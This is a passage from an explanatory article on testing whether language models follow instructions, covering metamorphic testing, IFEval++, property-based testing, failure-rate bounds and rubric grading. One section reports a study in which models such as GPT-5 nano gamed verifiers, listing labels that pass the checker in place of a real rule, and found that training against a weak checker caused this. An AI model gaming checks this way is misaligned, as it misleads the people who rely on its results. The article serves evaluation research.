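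They also wanted to make more use of passed tests, which testers usually don't investigate further. Suppose a program searches the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 for the number 25 and correctly reports position 6. Searches for the numbers on either side, 18 and 40, must then return positions 5 and 7. The faulty program in their example finds neither, because it skips an entry whenever it moves to the right half of the list. It found 25 only because that search happened not to need a skipped entry.

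Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, illustrate the method with the sine function. Few people know whether −0.5365 is the right value for sin(12). However, sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every x, so a correct program must return the same value for 12 and for π − 12, which is about −8.858. The general pattern has three steps:

1. Run the program on a *source input*, x₁.
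2. Change x₁ in a known way to get a *follow-up input*, x₂, and run the program again.
3. Check whether the two outputs are related as they should be.

A *metamorphic relation* states how outputs must be related when their inputs differ in a specified way. For example, if x₂ = π − x₁, then sin(x₂) = sin(x₁). Not every relation requires equal outputs. Adding a word to a web search, for instance, should never increase the number of results.

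A review by Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018), also titled *Metamorphic Testing*, distinguishes these relations from conditions on a single output, such as the rule that a sine must lie between −1 and 1. IFEval's checkers test conditions on a single output. The review also stresses that a metamorphic relation is necessary for correctness but not sufficient. A correct program always satisfies it, but a faulty one may too, as four faulty sine programs show:

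| Faulty program | sin(x) = sin(π − x) | sin(−x) = −sin(x) | Between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats x as degrees | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Returns the square of the sine | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Returns twice the sine | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Always returns 0 | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Each of the first three faults needs a different check, so it helps to use varied relations. The last program passes all three checks because its wrong answers are consistent with one another.

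### How many faults a few relations catch

Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2014), in *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, measured this for five Java programs that did tasks such as multiplying matrices and packing items into knapsacks. Students with no commercial experience wrote relations for the programs after three hours of training, and 99 of these relations were valid. The researchers then made 4,733 copies of the programs, each with one planted fault.

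The researchers compared the relations with two benchmarks. The weaker one detected a fault only if the program crashed, and the stronger one compared every output with that of the correct program. More than half of the relations, used individually, closed at least half of the gap in fault detection between the two benchmarks. All the relations for a program, used together, caught about as many faults as the stronger benchmark. For three programs they caught more, which was possible because the two methods used different test inputs.

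A few relations may be enough to catch most faults. According to Chen and colleagues' 2018 review, an average of three to six varied relations per program caught at least 90% of the faults that a full oracle could detect. The students' relations also revealed three real faults in the original code, which the researchers fixed before planting faults of their own.

These results come from programs with precise specifications, where a tester can derive a relation from the task's definition and compare the outputs exactly. A request for an email has no such definition, and two good emails rarely use the same words, so the tester has to decide what should stay the same between them.

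### Four relations for the delivery email

A tester can list the facts and commitments in each email: which delivery is late, any reason or new date, and anything the company offers. The tester can then apply the relations to these lists instead of the exact wording.

| Change to the request | Required relation | A failure it can expose | A failure it can't expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword it: "Friday's delivery is delayed. Please draft a warm email to our customers, 120 words at most, without promising a refund." | Both emails have the same facts and commitments | Only one wording leads to an offer of free shipping | Both emails invent the same reason for the delay |
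| Lower the limit from 120 words to 60 | The shorter email keeps the main facts and adds none | The model keeps the apology and cuts the news | Both emails leave out which delivery is late |
| Replace "do not promise a refund" with "promise a refund" | Only the second email promises a refund | The model never promises a refund, whatever the instruction | The first email tells customers that they can't have a refund |
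| Add "use two paragraphs" | The email keeps its content | The model writes two paragraphs of apology and no news | The email is cold with or without the new constraint |

A model that never offers refunds will pass a checker for the instruction "don't promise a refund" even if it ignores the instruction. Reversing the instruction, so that it asks for a refund promise, shows whether the instruction makes any difference to the model's answer.

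The test has to require more than a difference between the two emails, because two emails written for the same request usually differ anyway. Segura and colleagues call a relation *tight* if it is hard to satisfy by chance. "Only the second email promises a refund" is much tighter than "the emails are different".

The last relation works only if the added constraint is harmless. A 120-word email fits into two paragraphs, but a limit of 15 words would force the model to leave something out. With a harmless constraint, the relation could expose the kind of collapse that Yoon and colleagues found when they compared answers with and without a constraint.

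Randomness makes all four relations harder to interpret. Suppose a model invents a new delivery date in 30% of its emails, regardless of how the owner words the request. Exactly one of the two emails will then have an invented date in 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of pairs. The tester has found a real fault, but would be wrong to conclude that rewording caused it, because sending the original request twice would produce the same 42%.

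Because a model's output can vary from run to run, a tester can collect several emails for each wording and compare how often they contain an invented date. Statistical metamorphic testing uses this approach for programs whose output varies. If 1 of 20 emails has an invented date with the original wording and 9 of 20 do with the new wording, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time.

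### Ten versions of each IFEval prompt

In December 2025, Dong and colleagues tested whether models still pass IFEval when its prompts change slightly. They call the changed versions *cousin prompts*. Their benchmark, IFEval++, has 541 groups, each with one original prompt and nine cousins of three kinds. The prompt for a blog post on sleep has cousins like these:

- **Rephrasing:** the user asks for a "blog-style article" on the best strategies for a good night's sleep, still with at least 400 words.
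- **An extra constraint:** the post must also be plain text, with a blank line between paragraphs.
- **A changed constraint or task:** the post should have around 450 words instead of at least 400.

A model passes a group only if it passes every prompt in it. For a group of *k* prompts with answers y₁ to y_k,

reliable@k = 1 if all *k* answers pass, and 0 otherwise

The reported score is the share of groups that get a 1. When *k* is 1, this is ordinary accuracy.

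Dong and colleagues tested 46 models, all from 2025 or earlier. GPT-5 did best. It scored 95.9% on the original prompts, but its reliable@10 was 78.4%, a relative fall of 18.3%. The largest relative fall was 61.8%, for the very small Qwen3-0.6B. The ranking changed too. Among the 26 open models, Gemma-3-IT-27B came 17th on the original prompts but 7th on reliable@10.

A group of ten fails if even one answer in it fails, so GPT-5's fall does not mean that it failed 18% of the prompts. If each failed group contained exactly one failed answer, only about 2% of GPT-5's answers would have failed.

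Some fall is inevitable for any imperfect model. Ten independent attempts, each with a 95.9% chance of success, would all succeed 0.959¹⁰ = 66% of the time. This assumes that every prompt is equally difficult and that failures on different versions of a prompt are independent. But some constraints are hard however the user words them, so failures fall mostly in the same groups, which leaves more groups with no failures. GPT-5's score of 78.4%, though well above 66%, therefore doesn't show that it copes unusually well with changes to a prompt.

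A better comparison is with the same prompt repeated ten times. Dong and colleagues ran this test for four open models:

| Model | Accuracy on original prompts | Ten independent attempts (calculated) | Same prompt passed ten times | All ten versions passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 92.1% | 44% | 85.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 27% | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2% | 20% | 67.0% | 52.5% |
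| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.0% | 4% | 53.0% | 34.8% |

Every model scored far higher than it would have if its attempts had failed independently, so failures cluster. Every model also scored 12 to 18 points lower on ten versions of a prompt than on ten repeats of the same prompt, which suggests that changing the prompt has an effect beyond ordinary randomness. The comparison is inexact because the repeats used a setting that makes answers vary more than in the main test.

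Rewording explains only part of the loss. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct passed 88.9% of groups that contained the original prompt and three rephrasings. It passed 80.0% of groups when the rephrasings were replaced with three versions that added constraints, and 80.6% when they were replaced with three that changed the constraints or task. Adding constraints or changing the prompt in these ways can make the task harder, so failing those versions is different from being sensitive to wording.

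Faulty cousins could also lower the scores, since a single impossible prompt makes its whole group impossible to pass. If 1% of the cousins were faulty, almost 9% of groups could contain one. Dong and colleagues screened the cousins with a language model, which caught 2,997 of 3,000 deliberately flawed test cases. GPT-5 passed 78.4% of the groups, so at most 21.6% can be impossible.

IFEval++ is only partly a metamorphic test. It changes the prompts as a metamorphic test would, but IFEval's checkers still judge each answer separately instead of comparing the answers with each other. Ten posts could give contradictory advice about sleep and all pass. The checkers also ignore the extra constraint in the second kind of cousin prompt. The benchmark therefore measures how consistently a model meets the original kind of constraint, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't assess content.

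### Renaming the objects in a task

A relation can also test a single answer if that answer is a rule the tester can apply to more than one case. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues used this idea in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (April 2026) to find answers that satisfy a checker without solving the task.

In one set of tasks, a model is given descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and must find a general rule that distinguishes them. For example, train0 has a red car and is eastbound, while train1 has a blue car and is westbound. A good answer is "a train is eastbound if it has a red car", but a model could instead just write "train0 is eastbound, train1 is westbound". An ordinary checker accepts both answers because it only applies them to the listed trains and compares the labels.

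*Isomorphic perturbation testing* applies the same answer to a second version of the task, in which train0 is renamed t1 and train1 is renamed t2. All other properties, including the colors, stay the same. The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because it refers to trains that no longer exist. An answer that passes the original version and fails the renamed one counts as a shortcut.

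Each model answered 1,000 tasks. The number it solved with a general rule, calculated from the reported accuracies, puts the shortcuts in context:

| Model | Tasks solved with a general rule | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | about 820 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | about 800 | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium | about 680 | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low | about 550 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | about 470 | 368 |
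| Olmo 3.1 32B | about 390 | 13 |
| Olmo 3 32B | about 450 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | about 320 | 0 |

With more reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini took more shortcuts but also found many more real solutions. An ordinary checker would greatly overstate GPT-5 nano's performance, since over 40% of the answers it accepted would be shortcuts. Some shortcuts were hard to spot by eye. In one answer, GPT-5 wrote what looked like a rule, but it named individual cars instead of describing a property they shared.

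Helff and colleagues link the shortcuts to RLVR because none of the models they classify as trained without it produced any. This comparison is weak evidence, since they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and two Olmo 3 models trained with RLVR produced no shortcuts either.

Their training experiment is more convincing. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, one rewarded by the ordinary checker and the other by the checker with renamed objects. The training was otherwise identical. In the first run, the two checkers' scores began to separate around step 250, and by the end the ordinary checker's score was about 3.5 points higher, on a scale with a maximum of 10. In the second run, the gap stayed close to zero. This is good evidence that the weaker checker caused the shortcuts in this setting, though it comes from one small model and one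 kind of puzzle.

Renaming exposes only answers that depend on the names. In the two-train example, "a train is eastbound if it has no blue car" also passes both versions. If the red car is what matters, this rule is wrong, but the tester would need a train with a green car to find out.

The closest test for the delivery request is to change "Friday" to "Tuesday" and ask again, because an email isn't a rule that someone can apply to a second case. A model that has learned a stock email about a late Friday delivery would fail.

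### False alarms when the text is ordinary language

Renaming train0 to t1 can't change the puzzle, so if the verdict changes, an answer is wrong. Rewording ordinary language is less safe because it can change the meaning of an instruction. Suppose a tester rewords "do not promise a refund" as "do not mention refunds". An email written under the first instruction can include a helpful sentence about whom to contact for a refund, but one written under the second should leave it out. The test then counts this difference as a violation, although both emails are right.

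The largest source of data on such false alarms is *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025). The researchers collected 191 relations from 44 papers and built LLMORPH, a tool that runs 36 of them. They tested GPT-4 (the November 2023 version), Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2 on four tasks: answering questions about a passage, judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and identifying how two things in a text are related.

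In one case, GPT-4 had to decide whether a statement followed from another sentence. It first answered "neutral", meaning the sentence neither supported nor contradicted the statement. After a paraphrase, it answered "entailment", meaning the statement did follow. The two answers can't both be right if the paraphrase kept the meaning.

Across 561,267 tests, the three models violated the relations 18% of the time on average. Rates for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%. GPT-4 had the lowest overall rate, at 14%. LLMORPH changes the text a model works on but not the instruction, so the 18% doesn't show how often rewording an instruction would cause a violation. All three models are now old.

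Cho and colleagues read 967 of the violations and judged that 62% revealed a real fault. False alarms most often came from changing the text too much or too little. For example, a relation that adds spelling mistakes turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile, so the model could hardly be expected to give the same answer.

Comparing the answers caused false alarms too. For free-form answers, LLMORPH uses a language model to score how similar two texts are in meaning, and it treats the texts as equivalent if the score is above 0.8. This method often failed to match "unknown" with other ways of saying that the passage doesn't contain the answer. Some questions also had two good answers, such as "son" and "successor" for how Charles II was related to Charles I.

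Repeating a test and keeping only the violations that recur can discard real faults and keep the tester's own mistakes, because a badly changed input stays bad in every run. The researchers reran every violation nine more times, and 28% recurred in all ten runs. In the sample they had read, only 21% of the real faults recurred every time, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by a bad change to the text. For the delivery email, someone should therefore read the changed requests before the model gets them.

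### When a model is consistently wrong

Missed faults are a bigger problem than false alarms for anyone testing user intent. The datasets that Cho and colleagues used came with correct answers, so they could check how often a relation held even though the model's first answer was wrong:

| | First answer correct | First answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation holds | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

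By these rounded figures, the relations missed almost three quarters of the wrong first answers. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because the datasets sometimes count a valid alternative as wrong. In another 11% of tests, the first answer was correct but the relation still exposed a problem, usually because the second answer was wrong. Checking only the first answer would have missed these problems.

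Consistent errors are especially likely when a model misunderstands what the user wants, because the same misunderstanding can affect every version of the request. Suppose a model treats "do not promise a refund" as an instruction to rule refunds out. Its email says that customers can't have their money back, and so do the emails for the reworded request, the lower word limit and the added paragraph rule. When the tester reverses the instruction, the model promises a refund, as it should. All four relations hold, but the owner would reject every email except perhaps the one promising a refund, which only the tester asked for.

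Someone who knows what the owner wants can find this error by reading one email. Likewise, one known value, sin(π/2) = 1, is enough to show that the sine program that always returns 0 is wrong. A good result is also more useful when the tester knows that a relation holds. If the owner approves one email, and the emails for five rewordings have the same facts and commitments, the tester has good reason to think the owner would accept those facts and commitments in all six. The approval doesn't cover anything the tester didn't compare, such as whether the other five emails are warm.

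## Generating test cases from stated properties

Five rewordings and a lower word limit cover very little of what the company's owner might type. The next request might be about Monday's delivery, set a limit of 85 words and ask for two paragraphs. *Property-based testing* covers more of this range. The tester states a rule that must hold for every input of a given kind, and a program generates many such inputs at random and checks the rule on each.

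### Reversing a list twice

The method began with a testing tool for the programming language Haskell, which Claessen and Hughes (2000) described in *QuickCheck*. Their first example is a function that reverses a list, so that [1, 2, 3] becomes [3, 2, 1]. An ordinary test compares the output for one list with an answer that the programmer worked out beforehand. For randomly generated lists, predicting the answers would take a second program that reverses lists. The programmer can instead state a rule that needs no predicted answer:

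reverse(reverse(*xs*)) = *xs*

Here *xs* stands for any list, and the rule is the *property*. The code that produces the random lists is the *generator*. By default, QuickCheck tests the property on 100 lists and reports any list that breaks it.

Hughes (2020), in *How to Specify It!*, points out that a faulty function that returns every list unchanged also satisfies this property, although the single test with [1, 2, 3] would catch it. Claessen and Hughes give two other rules that together define list reversal completely. A list with one element must stay the same, and reversing two joined lists must give the same result as reversing each one and joining them in the opposite order. The faulty function breaks the second rule.

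A random counterexample may be long and full of irrelevant detail, so modern tools *shrink* it. They try slightly simpler versions of the failing input, keep any version that still fails, and stop when no simpler version does. Hughes demonstrates this with a false rule, that reversing a list leaves it unchanged. Suppose the first failing list is [0, 5, 5]. Removing one 5 leaves [0, 5], which still fails, and replacing the other 5 with 1 gives [0, 1], which also fails. Removing either element of [0, 1], or changing the 1 to 0, makes the rule hold, so [0, 1] is the final counterexample. Both elements are needed because the rule fails only for lists with at least two different elements. A user, Andy Gill, added shrinking to the original tool, and Claessen and Hughes described his extension in their paper.

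### A hundred passes on trivial inputs

How much passing tests show about a function depends on how the test cases are generated. Claessen and Hughes tested the property that inserting a number into a sorted list produces another sorted list. They generated random lists and discarded the unsorted ones. All 100 tests passed, but 43 of them used an empty list. In a similar run, only 19 lists had more than one element.

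Discarding unsorted lists skewed the tests toward short lists. A list with no elements or one element is always sorted, but only half of random two-element lists are, and longer ones are sorted even less often. A generator that produces only sorted lists solved the problem. In a larger case study, over 95% of the tests were of one easy kind until the researchers rewrote the generator, which reduced the share of trivial cases to between 20% and 25%.

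### Which properties caught the planted bugs

Hughes compared several kinds of property on a program that stores values under keys in a *binary search tree*, a branching structure that keeps the keys in order. He wrote eight faulty versions of the program and recorded which properties failed for each.

| Kind of property | Example | Bugs caught | Average tests until a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | After any operation, the keys are in order | 3 of 8 | Not reported |
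| Postcondition | After inserting a key, a search finds it | 8 of 8 | 77 |
| Metamorphic | Inserting two different keys in either order gives the same contents | 8 of 8 | 56 |
| Model-based | Each operation gives the same contents as the equivalent operation on a simple sorted list | 8 of 8 | 5.8 |

The averages include only properties that could detect the bug in question. They leave out one bug that made the generator itself produce invalid trees.

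Validity properties missed five of the eight bugs because they test only whether the output is well formed. In one faulty version, inserting a key deleted everything already in the tree, but the resulting one-key tree was still correctly ordered. Hughes notes that the program would pass every validity property even if all its operations returned an empty tree.

A format constraint is most like a validity property. "Reply in JSON" sets a condition on the form of the answer, whatever the request. A word limit fits the analogy less well, because the limit comes from the request. That technically makes it a postcondition, which relates an output to its input. But it uses only one number from that input, so an email that ignores the rest of the request can pass, much like the empty tree. This is only an analogy, and we can't estimate from eight planted bugs in one small program what share of a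 model's errors a format checker would miss.

Model-based properties found bugs fastest, but they need a simple, correct version of the program for comparison, and no such version exists for a task like writing a warm email. Hughes recommends metamorphic properties when a model would take too much work to build.

One of his results is useful for any kind of property. For the same bug, a postcondition took an average of 50 tests to fail, while a logically equivalent model-based property took 8.4. The postcondition looked up one random key in each tree, while the model-based property compared the entire contents. Generating an email with a language model usually takes far more computation than running a short checker on it, so it makes sense to run every available checker on every email.

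### Turning the delivery request into a template

To generate requests, the tester can replace parts of the delivery request with variables:

> Write an email of at most {number} words telling our customers that {day}'s delivery is late. Keep it warm, and do not promise {offer}. {extra constraints}

The generator picks a number, a day, an offer such as a refund or discount, and up to three extra constraints, like "use two paragraphs". One property is that the subject line and body together stay within the word limit for every combination.

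Trivial tests are a risk here too. Suppose the generator picks upper limits from 50 to 800 words in steps of 10. A model that ignores the limit and always writes 115 words would pass under 69 of the 76 possible limits. A better generator would mostly pick limits below the length the model writes when given no limit.

The generator can also produce impossible requests, such as five paragraphs in four words. Pyatkin and colleagues used a list of constraints that conflict with each other to avoid contradictions in their training prompts. The earlier *COLLIE* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) instead takes the values for its constraints from real text.

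COLLIE builds constraints from a small grammar with two basic forms. One counts something, as in "the word 'happy' appears at most three times", and the other fixes what appears at a position, as in "the third word is 'happy'". Both can apply to characters, words, sentences or paragraphs. Constraints can also be combined using "and" and "or". To fill in a structure such as "a sentence with *x* words whose third word is *y*", the system takes both values from a real sentence, so the constraint has at least one natural solution.

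Yao and colleagues used 13 structures and text from Wikipedia, news articles and Project Gutenberg to produce 2,080 test cases. GPT-4, the best of the five models they tested in 2023, met the constraints in 50.9% of cases. It always succeeded when a sentence had to begin with a given word, but only 40% to 60% of the time when the sentence had to end with one. Other researchers have since used the dataset to test new methods, for example in *Self-Steering Language Models* (2025).

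COLLIE's tasks have no request beyond the constraints. The model has to "generate a sentence" with no reader or purpose, so a pass doesn't show whether it can write for a reader or a purpose. A tester could apply the same idea to the delivery email by taking constraints from emails the company has already sent. If an old email about a late delivery has 94 words in two paragraphs, a request for a similar email with those two constraints can be met.

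### Changing only the word count

Before building IFEval++, Dong and colleagues ran a pilot experiment that varied only the length constraint. They took 48 IFEval prompts that specified a word count and had GPT-5-mini turn each one into a template. They filled each template with every combination of three relations ("at least", "at most" and "around") and 76 numbers from 50 to 800. This gave 48 × 3 × 76 = 10,944 prompts, which they ran on Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025.

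Performance depended heavily on the number in the instruction. Changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could make many prompts fail, even though any answer that meets the first limit also meets the second. Results varied most for "around". A benchmark that tests each prompt with a single number would miss this variation.

But the pilot doesn't show that 610 is special. Each combination of relation and number has 48 prompts, so four extra failures lower its pass rate by more than 8 points. Small changes to a prompt can also lead a model to write a quite different answer, and some of those answers will be just over the limit. Running the same prompts several times would show which differences between neighboring numbers persist.

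### Constraints outside the training list

A generator can also test whether a model has learned a general skill or only the cases in its training data. Pyatkin and colleagues studied this by training models on different sets of constraints with RLVR and testing them on IFEval and IFBench. Most of these experiments used Tülu 3 8B after preference training.

In the experiment on constraint types, the researchers always trained on their own 29 types and added 5, 10, 15, 20 or all 25 of IFEval's. The added types affected the IFBench score much less than the IFEval score, which was highest with all 25.

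The results by category show a similar difference for their final Tülu model, which had trained on IFEval's types but none of IFBench's:

| Category | Before RLVR | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval: letter case | 82.9% | 92.0% |
| IFEval: format | 94.2% | 99.2% |
| IFEval: keywords | 79.3% | 95.4% |
| IFEval: length | 68.6% | 89.3% |
| IFBench: counting | 45.3% | 53.1% |
| IFBench: format | 35.2% | 64.3% |
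| IFBench: words | 7.0% | 48.1% |
| IFBench: sentences | 13.3% | 36.7% |

The score for IFBench's word constraints rose from 7.0% to 48.1%, so some of the skill clearly transferred. But after training, the model met most constraints of the types it had practiced and far fewer of those in IFBench, partly because IFBench's are harder.

Another experiment kept the constraint types the same and changed the numbers. For "at most N sentences", for example, the model trained on values from 20 to 40 and the test used values from 1 to 20. Models trained on a different range from the test's consistently scored lower on IFEval than models trained on the same range. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked about as well as training on the test's range, and often better. This suggests that models learn a constraint partly through the particular values they practice. In the sentence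 example, however, the training limits may also have been too loose to teach the model much, since most answers have fewer than 20 sentences anyway.

The researchers also left out one category of constraint at a time. Leaving out length or keywords lowered the IFEval score most, while leaving out letter case or format made little difference. The table shows that the model already met 94.2% of IFEval's format constraints before this training, so it had little left to learn about format. The result therefore doesn't show that models can learn format from other constraints.

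Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt gave better results on both IFEval and IFBench than training with up to three, even though IFEval's prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench's at most two.

For a tester, the lesson is to generate values, types and combinations that the published benchmarks don't contain.

### When the property becomes a rate

A list-reversing function that fails once has a bug and will fail on that list every time. A language model can satisfy the same request 49 times and fail the fiftieth, so few models would satisfy "every email stays within the limit" over enough runs. A more useful property is that the failure rate over random requests and answers is below some level, such as 1%.

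Suppose the tester generates 300 independent requests, collects one email for each, and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *q*, the chance of this result is (1 − *q*)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − *q*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The failure rate is therefore below about 1%, with 95% confidence. The 3/*n* limit from the *CAPITU* audit is a shortcut for this calculation. Drug-safety researchers use this "rule of three" when nobody in a trial has had a particular side effect, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. QuickCheck's default of 100 tests would give a limit of about 3%.

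The same reasoning supports much stricter claims if there are enough tests. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) discusses software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. It takes 4,603 tests without a failure to show with 99% confidence that the software fails less than once in 1,000 demands. If one failure occurs, the total rises to 6,636.

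They also warn against repeating a test until the system passes, because even a bad system will pass eventually. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of handling 300 requests without a failure. If the test is run 14 times, the chance that it passes at least once is about 50%. The tester should therefore decide beforehand how many failures to allow. A test that allows one failure needs 473 requests to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, compared with 299 for a test that allows none.

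The 3/*n* limit is also valid only if the requests are independent. If all 10,944 prompts in the word-count pilot had passed, the limit on the failure rate would be just under 0.03%. But the prompts came from only 48 templates, and some faults might affect every prompt from one template and none from the others. For those faults, the sample size is 48, and the limit would be about 6% of templates.

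### Generated requests and real requests

The 1% limit applies only to requests like those the generator produces. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) gives an example in which a system passes 3,000 tests of five kinds, so its failure rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Only 6 of the tests, or 0.2%, are of the rarest kind. If that kind makes up 10.2% of real use, the limit rises to about 4%.

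Six passes are weak evidence because they are compatible with a failure rate as high as 39% for that kind of demand, and 39% of 10.2% is about 4%. Adding 300 tests of the rare kind would lower the limit to about 0.2%.

Suppose only 6 of the 300 generated requests for the delivery email have limits below 60 words, but half of the owner's real requests do. By the same calculation, the model could fail on up to 20% of the owner's real requests, even though all 300 test emails passed. The tester can reduce this risk by copying the mix of lengths, topics and constraints in the owner's past requests, then adding tests for kinds of requests that are rare now but could become common.

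The calculation also assumes that the checker detects every failure. If it accepts some emails that are too long, the limit applies only to the failures it can detect.

### Shrinking a failing request

Suppose a generated request is for an email of at most 60 words about Tuesday's late delivery, with a warm tone, two paragraphs, no promise of a refund and the support team's name at the end. The model writes 74 words. Any of the other four conditions might have contributed to the extra length, so the tester removes them one at a time.

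Because of the model's randomness, one email per version isn't enough. If the original request fails only 2% of the time, the next email will almost certainly pass whatever the tester removes, and the removed condition will look like the cause. The tester should first repeat the original request and shrink it only if it fails often. The results might look like this:

| Version of the request | Emails over the limit | Decision |
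|---|---|---|
| Original | 13 of 20 | Start shrinking |
| Remove "two paragraphs" | 12 of 20 | Leave it out |
| Also remove the refund condition | 14 of 20 | Leave it out |
| Also remove the support team's name | 12 of 20 | Leave it out |
| Also remove "keep it warm" | 1 of 20 | Put it back |
| Raise the limit from 60 to 70 words | 11 of 20 | Keep 70 |
| Raise the limit from 70 to 80 words | 2 of 20 | Go back to 70 |

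The remaining request is for a warm email of at most 70 words about Tuesday's late delivery. It suggests that the model's warm emails tend to run 70 to 80 words, even when the limit is lower. The tester might read them and find that the model always adds the same two sentences of apology. The tester can then check whether other requests for warmth have the same effect, a possibility that would have been hard to guess from the original failure.

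A request must still make sense after it is shrunk. In Hughes's tree example, an automatic shrinker turned valid trees into invalid ones, which produced misleading failures until he made it discard the invalid trees. In the email example, removing the word limit would leave nothing to test. Numbers in a list shrink toward zero, but a limit of zero words would make every email fail, so the tester raises the limit to find the easiest request that still produces a failure.

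When a test fails, the model may not be at fault. Claessen and Hughes found that their errors were divided roughly evenly between the generators, the stated properties and the programs under test. A short failing request makes it easier to tell which of these caused the error, and generated cases can expose a faulty checker, as in Ray's fuzzing.

### What the generator can't supply

A model could answer every request from the template with "The delivery is late." Those four words would pass at every word limit from 50 to 800, and increasing the number of requests from 300 to 300,000 would not reveal a problem. If the tester added the property that the email must name the right day, the model would fail. But "Friday's delivery is late" would pass both checks for a request about Friday, even though the owner had asked for a warm email to customers.

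Each new property catches failures that the earlier ones missed, but someone has to think of it and find a way to check it. Every request the template generates includes "Keep it warm", but none of the properties so far tests whether the model followed that instruction.

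## Grading by rubric, model judge and human sample

A person can judge whether an email is warm, and so can a language model, with more errors, but no ordinary program can do it reliably. To make such judgments easier to repeat and compare, a tester can write a *rubric*, a list of separate criteria for one request. A person or a model judge then marks each criterion yes or no.

For the delivery email, the part of the rubric that covers "keep it warm" and "do not promise a refund" might look like this:

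| Criterion | Right answer | Note for the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the email recognize that the delay may cause customers trouble? | Yes | "We know some of you had weekend plans" is enough. "We are sorry" alone is not. |
| 2. Could a customer fairly read any sentence as curt, sarcastic or blaming? | No | "Thank you for not contacting us" is an example. |
| 3. Does the email commit the company to returning any of the customer's money? | No | Any wording counts, including "on the house". Refusing a refund or inviting questions about refunds does not count. |

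The first two criteria replace "warm", and the third replaces the search for the word "refund". A judge who applied them as written would reject the cold email that passed the word list and accept the kind one that failed it. Applying the third criterion also gives the right verdict on all ten sentences used to test the refund checker.

Some cases remain unclear, such as whether "We will make this right" commits the company to paying anything. The owner has to decide, and the tester can add the decision to the notes. The judge also needs relevant facts that aren't in the email, such as how many earlier deliveries were late.

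### All criteria met, or the share met

A benchmark can combine the verdicts in two ways, much as IFEval does. *All met*, like IFEval's prompt-level accuracy, scores an answer 1 if it meets every criterion and 0 otherwise. *Share met* scores each answer by the share of its criteria that it meets, then averages these scores. Some benchmarks instead pool the criteria from all answers, as IFEval's instruction-level accuracy does, so an answer with ten criteria counts twice as much as one with five. Yoon and colleagues pool criteria this way in one of their tests.

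Scoring each constraint separately can give a very different impression of the same answers than scoring whole tasks. *CIFE* (Gunnu, Guttula and Patel, 2025) tested 14 models on 1,000 Python tasks with an average of seven constraints each. The strong models met over 90% of the constraints, but met all of them in only 39% to 66% of tasks. A model that meets each constraint 90% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all seven about 48% of the time (0.9⁷), which is within that range.

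The difference grows with the number of criteria. In *MTAC-IFBench*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents about 13 constraints at each turn of a conversation. GLM-5.2, the best of the 11 models they tested in September 2026, broke about 20% of the constraints, and most models met every constraint in fewer than 10% of turns. Readers therefore need to know the number of criteria to interpret an all-met score.

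The share of criteria met has a different weakness, because it treats all criteria as equally important. An email that promises a refund when the rubric forbids it, but meets the other nine criteria, would score 90%, although the owner couldn't send it. Splitting "warm" into two criteria also gives warmth twice the weight of a requirement with one. Checking whether all criteria are met is a better test of whether the owner could send the email without editing it, if the owner would insist on every criterion. The share met is more useful for finding which requirements cause the failures.

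### AdvancedIF

Two benchmarks from 2024, InFoBench and FollowBench, helped establish this kind of grading. InFoBench has 500 prompts, and people wrote the grading criteria. FollowBench has 1,852 prompts at five levels of difficulty, with criteria generated by models. Researchers still use both, mostly as extra tests or as material for newer benchmarks.

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger benchmark from Meta, with 1,645 conversations. Human experts wrote all the prompts and rubrics. The experts came from Surge AI, a company that sells training data, according to an earlier version of the paper (He and colleagues, 2025). Each expert wrote the rubrics for their own prompts, which should keep the criteria close to what they meant. Other people then reviewed the rubrics in several rounds. A rubric can have up to 20 criteria.

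In one conversation, the user first asks for 10 to 15 family-friendly songs, then rules out the Beatles, and finally asks for different suggestions. The rubric for the last answer has one criterion for each of these four conditions. A program could count the songs and search for Beatles titles, but deciding whether a song is family-friendly takes judgment.

The benchmark covers three skills. The first is following a single complex message, with conditions on matters such as tone, audience, format and length. The second is following instructions from earlier in a conversation. The third is following a *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user writes anything. The percentages below are all-met scores for models from 2025, with extended reasoning switched on:

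| Skill | Conversations | Average criteria | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single complex message | 402 | 7.4 | 86.9% | 83.4% | 75.9% |
| Earlier instructions | 736 | 6.1 | 73.9% | 73.3% | 61.8% |
| System prompt | 507 | 9.8 | 72.8% | 67.3% | 53.8% |
| Average of the three | | | 77.9% | 74.7% | 63.8% |

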